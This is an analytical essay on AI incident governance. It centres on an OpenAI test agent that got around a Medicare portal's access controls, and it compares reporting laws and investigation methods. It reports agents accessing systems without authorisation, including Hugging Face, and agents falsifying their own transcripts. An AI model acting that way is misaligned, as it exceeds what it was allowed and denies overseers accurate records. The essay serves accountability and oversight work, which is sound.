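Seven weeks after the Australian government announced the members of the Cyber Incident Review Board, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally got into a government website without permission. The website publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by searching the web and running software.

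Nobody was hurt, so a coroner would have had no reason to investigate. But much as after many deaths in custody, the organisation involved held the evidence. OpenAI discovered the breach from its own records, and the government knew nothing about it for twelve weeks, until the company sent an email.

### From the breach to the announcement

Much of the public record comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released them to parliament on 23 November 2026 after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has a timeline based on them, which supplies most of the dates up to 19 September.

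| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
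| 19 September | By this date, the Prime Minister's office knows |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer testifies to a parliamentary committee |
| 10 November | The government publishes recommendations and promises a regulator |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent got around the portal's access controls and retrieved both public and non-public files. Albanese dates this to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

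OpenAI sent the email about four weeks after recording the incident. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

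The government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models, nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, dates Services Australia's first request for details to 12 days after OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

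A reporting law could have shortened OpenAI's delay but not the government's. Officials also need a place to receive reports and someone with authority to act on them.

The direct harm appears to have been small. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", and said there had been no "broader compromises" to the country's network (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The information the agent took has since become public, according to McGuirk (2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*).

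### Who held the evidence

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began searching the records of billions of earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour, and came across the Medicare incident.

By October the search covered about 50 petabytes of data, occupied around 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. An Australian investigator could not repeat the search without access to the data and similar computing power. OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, held the records and used its own AI models to help review them.

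Kwon agreed with a committee member's suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The admission is important because Services Australia owned the server and had twelve weeks to notice an intruder. A prison can try to conceal how someone died but can't easily hide the death, whereas the victim of an AI incident may never learn that it happened.

OpenAI's email seems to have been fairly candid. It described the flaw, listed what the agent had done and offered further evidence. Cruise, by contrast, left the dragging out of its written report to the regulator. But the public can see an independent check of only part of OpenAI's account.

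Services Australia's security staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had the flaw OpenAI described, but the flaw's existence does not show what the agent did with it.

The evidence about files on the server is less clear. In September, Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that this was still under forensic investigation and that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate it. But in an email that became public later that month, OpenAI had already told Services Australia that the model created a small test file. Services Australia may have found the files in its own records, which would be independent confirmation, or it may only have repeated what OpenAI had told it.

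The most important reassurance, that the agent saw no patient records, is also hard to assess. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of such access. In November Albanese said that no personal information was "believed" to have been accessed and that an investigation was continuing. The government may well have good evidence from its own servers, but it has not published any.

The public also could not check how many websites were involved. By the time Kwon testified, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a notice from the company about a sixth. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI knew of no Australian incidents beyond those already public, but would adjust its approach if it found more.

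Even perfect server records would not explain the cause. They might show each request the agent made, but not its instructions, what it had learned to do in training, or whether OpenAI's staff had seen similar behaviour before. The agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Before it reached the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An investigator would need OpenAI's records and answers from its staff to find out why the company had given such a model access to the internet and why nobody stopped it after the first attempt.

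### The rapid review

The government's first response, in September, was to commission a review by its own agencies. The Prime Minister's department ran it with Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Office of AI and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

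Services Australia was therefore helping to review a breach of its own website and its own slow response. The reviewers needed its technical knowledge, and there is no evidence that it misled them. But the Queensland police's review of their own Palm Island investigation shows how uncritical an agency can be when it reviews its own work. No outside body has published an assessment of the Medicare review.

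On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not publish the findings or the report. Albanese suggested national security was the reason. This is plausible, since a detailed report on weak points in government systems could help the next intruder. But it does not explain why the government could not publish a redacted version, as coroners can when evidence raises security concerns.

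Secrecy also let ministers choose what the public heard. Marles said the report showed that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He may be right, but the agency had missed an intrusion for twelve weeks, and nobody outside the government can read the passage he relied on or any qualifications attached to it.

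Most of the recommendations concern preparing for the next incident. Agencies should train their staff in AI, strengthen basic defences and connect fewer systems to the internet. Those responsible for national crisis plans should consider how AI could affect the hazards the plans cover and report by the end of 2026. Other recommendations are tentative. The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it would not commit the government to introducing such reporting. As EconoTimes noted, the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date for reporting.

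### The parliamentary hearings

The second inquiry took place largely in public. Both houses of parliament had appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Medicare incident became one of many subjects in the committee's inquiry into AI's risks and opportunities and whether existing laws, including those on copyright, were adequate.

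| | Rapid review | Joint select committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | The Prime Minister's department and five other government bodies | Government and opposition members of both houses |
| Subject | The government's arrangements for AI-driven cyber incidents | AI in general, including jobs, copyright and national security |
| OpenAI's public testimony | None | Jason Kwon, on 6 October |
| Published | 18 recommendations, without the report or findings | A final report with more than 40 recommendations |

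Kwon flew from the United States to testify in Sydney. He apologised, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he also promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and add monitoring during training. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the committee that his company had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none. He said it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner".

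These statements were useful, particularly Kwon's explanation for the delay, which gave the public something specific to judge. But they came from the companies, and the committee had no way to check Anthropic's search of its records or OpenAI's.

Altman did not attend. Pearlman wrote that Altman had declined to appear, but *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the joint committee had not asked him. A separate Senate inquiry, led by the Greens, was mainly about the effects of AI and data centres on communities. It had invited Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a hearing in Canberra on 1 October, but neither went. Both companies said the invitation had come too late, and Anthropic asked for another date. The inquiry's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, objected that "this can't all be done behind closed doors".

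Either committee would have struggled to force them to come. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and documents, and parliament can punish people who refuse, but it has no practical way to enforce a summons against someone who stays in the United States. A committee could summon a company's employees in Australia, though they may know little about how staff in California trained or tested a model. OpenAI sent Kwon voluntarily and could choose which executive to send. Andrew Walker faced the same limit when he told Meta and Pinterest to send executives to London for the inquest into Molly Russell's death.

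Attendance alone does not guarantee good evidence. The day after the hearing, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the committee's deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions beforehand.

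Duniam had a point, but a coroner would not normally have to rely on a professor to volunteer questions. Counsel assisting would have spent months with the documents and prepared a list of issues before calling Kwon. The committee questioned him less than two weeks after Albanese revealed the breach and seven weeks before Gallagher released the government's emails. One member asked him for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI. The question was within the committee's broad task but did not help establish why an agent had broken into a government website.

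The committee sent early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also thought companies should be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them. Embedded experts could solve part of the evidence problem, because they might see an incident before the company decided what to disclose. Their usefulness would depend largely on whether they could publish their findings and who could remove them.

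There was also a dispute about the committee's independence. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference. A Labor MP, Jo Briskey, chairs the committee, and members of the governing party sit on it, so some contact with ministers would not be surprising. But the committee was advising the government partly on an incident the government had handled poorly, whereas a coroner investigating a prison does not share a party with the minister who runs it.

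The final report, released in late November, proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI and supported an AI safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. None of its recommendations is law yet.

### The planned regulator and new duties

Albanese had promised the regulator when he released the review's recommendations on 10 November. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would set national AI standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Frontier AI means the most advanced models available at the time.

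Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment, and identify and manage serious risks. They would also have to allow independent assessments of their models by the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department. They would have to notify the government quickly of incidents, including "misaligned behaviour" (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions). The regulator could impose "significant penalties" for breaches, though the government has not specified the amounts.

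Including the development stage is important because OpenAI had not released the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. A law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it.

The reporting duty goes further than the review, which recommended considering one. Companies now decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), and the duty would change that. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

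But a duty to report incidents works only if the company finds them. If the deadline ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the breach in August, about a month earlier than it did. It would not have broken the rule in June or July, because it had not yet looked. A company that searched its records less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to report and might appear safer. The requirement for security controls could close this gap if it obliged developers to monitor their agents during training and search for past incidents. The government has not yet published that level of detail.

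Criminal penalties are a more distant possibility. The review recommended that agencies consider them for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", and suggested a separate "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and its developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported that no other country has such a law.

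The offence is meant to deal with the lack of a human culprit. OpenAI says nobody there intended the agent to break into the portal, and it is unclear whether the breach violated any existing Australian law. Tony Burke, the Minister for Cyber Security, compared the problem to a loaded gun, saying there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the new offence, prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, but not that anyone intended the break-in. They would need the company's test results, internal warnings and monitoring records, and OpenAI would still hold most of this evidence.

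A criminal offence could also discourage the kind of search that uncovered the Medicare breach. OpenAI's review produced a record of its own agents' misconduct, and a lawyer for a company facing prosecution might recommend a narrower search or a vaguer email. At an inquest, a self-incrimination certificate reduces witnesses' fear that their testimony will be used against them. The announced plans include no equivalent for companies that report incidents early.

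### No requirement for a public investigation

None of the measures the government has announced would require an independent public investigation after a serious AI incident. If another agent broke into a government website after the law took effect, its developer would have to notify the government. The regulator could penalise the company for breaking the rules, the AI Safety Institute could test the model, and the Cyber Incident Review Board could review the incident. But no one would have to hold a hearing, question the developer's staff in public or publish an account of what went wrong.

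The government has some good reasons for putting prevention first. Albanese argued that the law needs to "get ahead" of a fast-changing technology. He said the direct effects were minor this time, but "in other areas there might be more serious implications". Rules that apply before an incident may prevent more harm than an inquiry afterwards. It would also make little sense to hold something like an inquest every time an agent downloads unpublished statistics.

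The government also wants investment from the same companies. Albanese spoke of the "generational opportunity" that AI offers Australia, and the review urged the government to encourage frontier AI companies to set up research, training and safety work there. These aims are compatible with strict rules, but they are a reason not to leave investigations entirely to ministers and their departments, because a public finding that a major investor had been reckless would embarrass a government that had sought its investment.

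Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, was more concerned about who would test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents, and wanted the government to set skill requirements for them. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the plan.

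## Laws that make developers report AI incidents

Australia is still planning to make AI companies report incidents, but the European Union and California already do, and New York will follow in 2027. Such laws are needed because, as the Medicare breach showed, a government may not know about an incident until the company reports it. Reporting an incident, investigating its cause and publishing the results are separate duties, and an inquest into a death in custody normally involves all three. The AI laws mainly require a report, leave much of the investigation to the company and make very little public.

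### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list them:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
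- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the patient's death could qualify even though the doctor chose the treatment. But the harm must have happened. If an engineer stops an AI system from shutting down a power station, there is no serious incident to report, although engineers could learn just as much from the near miss. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses.

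The Act's main reporting rule also covers only "high-risk" systems. These are certain regulated products, safety components of such products, and systems for use in eight sensitive areas, such as education and law enforcement. The European Commission places chatbots and AI companions in a lighter category, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It cites an estimate from when the Act was being drafted that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk either.

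Companies and regulators may disagree about what is serious enough to report. According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a key problem is that this threshold is hard to apply uniformly. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) until September, and then only for consultation.

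### The report and the company's own investigation

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text of the rule as amended in July 2026, sets the reporting deadlines. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must report to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks whether products are safe and legal. The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The final deadline depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

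| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

After a death, the developer must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later, which is sensible because finding the cause can take months. Reporting in two stages also leaves less excuse for a delay like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach.

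The developer must then investigate the incident "without delay", assess the risk and correct the problem. The company that may be at fault therefore investigates first, much as Queensland police first investigated the death of Mulrunji.

To protect evidence, the Act bars the developer from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, until it has informed the authorities. But the developer doesn't need their permission to make such changes. The rule also covers only changes made as part of an investigation, so it might not stop a routine update from replacing the model.

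The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate product safety measures, such as a recall. These may protect other users quickly, but Article 73 does not require the authority to establish the cause, question witnesses, hear from the victim's family or publish an account of what happened.

### What European authorities can demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities that decide to look further can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data that the developer used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if other checks have not been enough and they need it to judge whether the system complies with the Act.

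*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, expanded the role of the European Commission's AI Office, which now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Developers of high-risk systems in this group must report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

Some of the Office's new powers resemble a coroner's. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They can also order the company to keep data, provide access to the system and explain how it works, and can appoint independent experts to help.

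A company may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. A New South Wales coroner cannot threaten a comparable financial penalty.

Even so, the AI Office has no duty to investigate, whereas a coroner must hold an inquest into a death in custody even if no one is suspected of breaking the law. The AI Office can ask questions on its own initiative, but it can open a formal investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has broken the Act. If a developer appeared to have followed every rule and its system still killed someone, the AI Office might have no basis for a formal investigation.

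The Office can enter premises only within the EU, which also limits what it can inspect at an American company. It can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a coroner or a bereaved family's lawyer might struggle to get it.

### The most capable models

A separate rule, Article 55, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Article doesn't set a deadline in days.

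This rule can apply to an ordinary chatbot that is not high-risk if its underlying model is powerful enough. The Commission's reporting form states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to stay silent.

Two OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the reporting threshold is. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) described a case in which the company may have reported more than the law required. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv noted that the law was not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

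Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. A break-in can reveal a dangerous fault in a model without causing any of the harms the Act lists.

The EU AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

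This is the closest any of these laws has come to an independent inquiry into an AI incident. However, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

### When the EU rules apply

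Developers of the most capable models have had to report incidents involving them since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty a year later.

The rules for high-risk systems are more confusing. Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for systems for use in the listed sensitive areas, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk and that it has nothing to report. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the rules facing delay.

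The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps using an old system to assess loan applications, for example, might never have to comply. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies only to developers of frontier models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues describe as any of the following:

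- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

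A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, but it doesn't have to have hurt anyone. This part of California's definition therefore covers a kind of warning sign that the EU definition leaves out.

The developer must report the incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary containing only anonymised and combined information.

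New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect in 2027. An earlier version defined safety incidents in terms of harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report incidents and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them.

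Neither state requires public disclosure of the incidents, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

### One death under each law

Suppose the online pharmacy customer who received a dangerous dose from a chat assistant lived in Lyon and died in December 2026. A Californian company developed the assistant and the powerful model behind it, and a French pharmacy deployed the assistant.

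Article 73 would probably not require a report, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Even after August 2028, a pharmacy's chat assistant might not count as high-risk. If it counted as high-risk because it was a medical device, the AI Act would require a report only for a breach of fundamental rights, and the separate rules on medical devices would cover the death.

Article 55 is more promising, because it would probably require the developer to tell the AI Office about the death if the model counts as having systemic risk. But the developer might never hear of the death, since the article doesn't require deployers such as the pharmacy to report it.

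California would probably not require a report, and neither would New York if the same thing happened in 2027. One fatal answer would not count as a catastrophe, a theft of weights or an obvious loss of control. But if the assistant were an agent that ignored its instructions and changed the customer's prescription, the developer might have to report a loss of control that had caused a death.

None of these laws would guarantee an independent inquiry. The AI Office could investigate if it suspected that the developer had broken the Act. If the customer had died in England, a coroner would have had to investigate because the death was unnatural, but might have struggled to get evidence from California.

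| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Who investigates | Power to compel evidence | Publication | Duty to respond to recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or other listed harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | Developer; authority if it chooses | Yes, with limits on source code | No duty to publish reports | None, but authorities can order changes |
| EU, most capable models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Developer; AI Office if it chooses | AI Office can demand information | No duty to publish reports | None |
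| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No independent inquiry required | General state enforcement powers | Anonymised yearly summary | None |
| New York, from 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | No independent inquiry required | General state enforcement powers | No duty to disclose incidents | None |
| New South Wales inquest | Death in custody | As soon as possible | Coroner | Searches, subpoenas and compelled answers | Public hearing and findings | Ministers within six months, under a memorandum |

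An order from a European authority is stronger than a coroner's recommendation because the company has to obey it. But the order applies only to that company, whereas a coroner can also make recommendations to the regulator, the pharmacy and the government, any of which may have been able to prevent the death.

### Voluntary databases

Most of what the public can read about AI incidents comes from voluntary databases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and includes alleged harms and near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news.

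These databases cover many cases that the laws leave out, but they have no power to obtain evidence, and their coverage depends heavily on a few people. Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). Four named people had submitted about half of them. People who submitted incidents received no reward, and the researchers thought privacy worries might discourage others from doing so. Most of the database's leading news sources were American or British.

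Mengesha and colleagues found that such databases also favour sudden, dramatic events over slow or widespread harm. Simply counting entries can be misleading too. When they searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because one entry can describe a single death and another can summarise a company's figures for many users.

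Entries can also rise because more people are using AI or because journalists are paying more attention. To tell whether the systems are becoming more dangerous, researchers would need to know how many people use them, and companies rarely publish that number.

### Missing reports and the case for confidentiality

Mandatory reporting should produce better data, but only if companies detect the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that makes it hard for users to complain could miss many problems. The pharmacy customer's family, for instance, might complain to the pharmacy without knowing which company built the assistant.

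Reports may also contain too little information to explain what caused an incident. Sidhu and colleagues write that the Commission's forms include open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, with firm conclusions left for the final report. They warn that such questions may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

Mengesha and colleagues criticise the laws as too narrow and the EU for not requiring anyone to combine the reports or publish them. National authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident, so it could notice the same fault appearing in several countries, but a hospital using the faulty system might not find out.

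AI companies can make a reasonable case for keeping incident reports confidential. A detailed report could help criminals exploit a weakness before the developer has fixed it, or reveal trade secrets to competitors. It may also contain a user's medical history or private conversations, which can sometimes identify the person even after the name is removed. If companies expected every early report to become public, they might have their lawyers make it as vague as possible. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential.

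These are good reasons to delay publication and remove sensitive details, as the NTSB and coroners sometimes do, but not to keep the whole account secret permanently. In the Lyon case, the AI Office could wait until the developer had fixed the assistant and leave out the customer's name and medical history. It could still explain why the assistant had recommended a fatal dose, though the AI Act does not require it to.

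## Finding the cause when the developer holds the evidence

To explain why the online pharmacy's assistant recommended a fatal dose, an investigator would have to reconstruct the conversation and then work out what in the system produced the answer. The developer would hold most of the evidence for both tasks, and some of it could disappear within weeks.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to organise the search. They borrow from aviation and other industries in which investigators trace an accident from the final mistake back to the conditions that made it likely. They sort the possible causes into three groups:

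- system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the training method, the hidden instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools;
- contextual factors, which depend on the particular use, such as an ambiguous request, an out-of-date document or a tool that fails;
- cognitive errors, which are visible mistakes in doing the task, such as overlooking a fact, misunderstanding it, choosing badly or carrying out a good plan wrongly.

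The last term does not imply that a model thinks like a person. Naming the error also only begins to explain it. Suppose the assistant overlooked the customer's kidney disease. The leaflet it consulted may have listed doses only for healthy adults, a contextual factor. The assistant's hidden instructions may also have discouraged follow-up questions, a system factor. Correcting the leaflet would not fix the instructions, so an investigator who stopped at the first cause could leave other customers in danger.

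### What to preserve

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, outputs and written reasoning | Developer or deployer; the user may have a copy of the conversation | Routine deletion, or an agreement to store nothing |
| Exact model version and settings | Developer | An update replaces the model, or the developer withdraws it |
| Hidden instructions | Developer and deployer | Staff change the text without keeping the old version |
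| Tool records | Developer, deployer, user or an outside website | The web page, account or database changes |
| Safety-filter records | Whoever runs the filter | The company keeps only the cases that the filter flagged |
| Training and test history | Developer | Staff did not record what changed between versions |
| Staff messages | Developer, deployer and individual employees | Automatic deletion, or use of personal phones |

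A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives with every conversation but users normally do not see. It is short and easy to change, so an investigator needs the wording that was in force when the harm occurred. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that its developer, xAI, attributed this to a change in the system prompt. An investigator who saw only a corrected prompt would have missed the cause.

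The logs are usually the most urgent evidence, because companies delete them on a schedule. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A family that took two months to discover a relative's conversations could find that the developer had already deleted its copy.

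Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an incident needs investigation. They would keep logs longer when an agent does risky work, such as helping with financial decisions. This is a sensible compromise, because storing every private conversation indefinitely would put users' privacy at risk.

An order to preserve evidence after the pharmacy customer's death would have to cover more than the conversation. The developer would need to keep a copy of the model and its settings, including the one that controls how randomly it chooses words. The pharmacy would need to keep the leaflet and the instructions it gave the model. Unlike a body, a stored model does not decay, and an investigator can test a copy without damaging the original. But a copy is much less useful without the documents and tools the model was using.

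The order should also cover records of how people made decisions. Sidhu and colleagues name design changes after launch, lists of known risks, and the steps by which staff approved changes or passed on concerns. They also note that signs of an incident can be scattered among several companies, none of which sees them all. A notice to the developer alone would miss some of these records.

An AI agent may also falsify its own records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It estimated that agents had deliberately falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Technical resets had also removed small parts of most transcripts.

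OpenAI copied the agents' shared message board on 20 July, after agents had gained extensive control over some of the company's systems. METR thought the agents had probably not altered the messages but could not rule it out. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems.

### Running the system again

An investigator with the right version of an AI system can repeat the same conversation hundreds of times and change one condition to see what happens, whereas a coroner cannot repeat a death in a cell to see whether an earlier check would have prevented it.

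The investigator first restores the model, settings, hidden instructions, documents and tools, then sends the customer's messages again. One safe answer proves little, because the system generates its words partly at random. The investigator therefore repeats the conversation many times and counts the dangerous answers, then removes one suspected cause and repeats the test.

Suppose the hidden instructions told the pharmacy's assistant to state a dose directly instead of referring the customer to a pharmacist. The investigator tests the assistant with and without this instruction and gets these invented results:

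| Test | Runs | Dangerous answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Without the instruction | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |

The dangerous answer is six times as common with the instruction. The excess share is the proportion of those dangerous answers above the number that would be expected anyway:

1 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.83, or about 83%.

In other words, about two of the 12 dangerous answers would probably have occurred without the instruction, and about ten would not.

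The investigator can put the chance that the instruction caused the fatal answer at 83% only if the two sets of runs differ in nothing except the instruction and closely match the original conversation. A chance that high would easily meet a coroner's usual standard of more likely than not. But if the investigator used typical questions about doses and the customer had asked about an unusual combination of medicines, the average rates might not apply to that customer.

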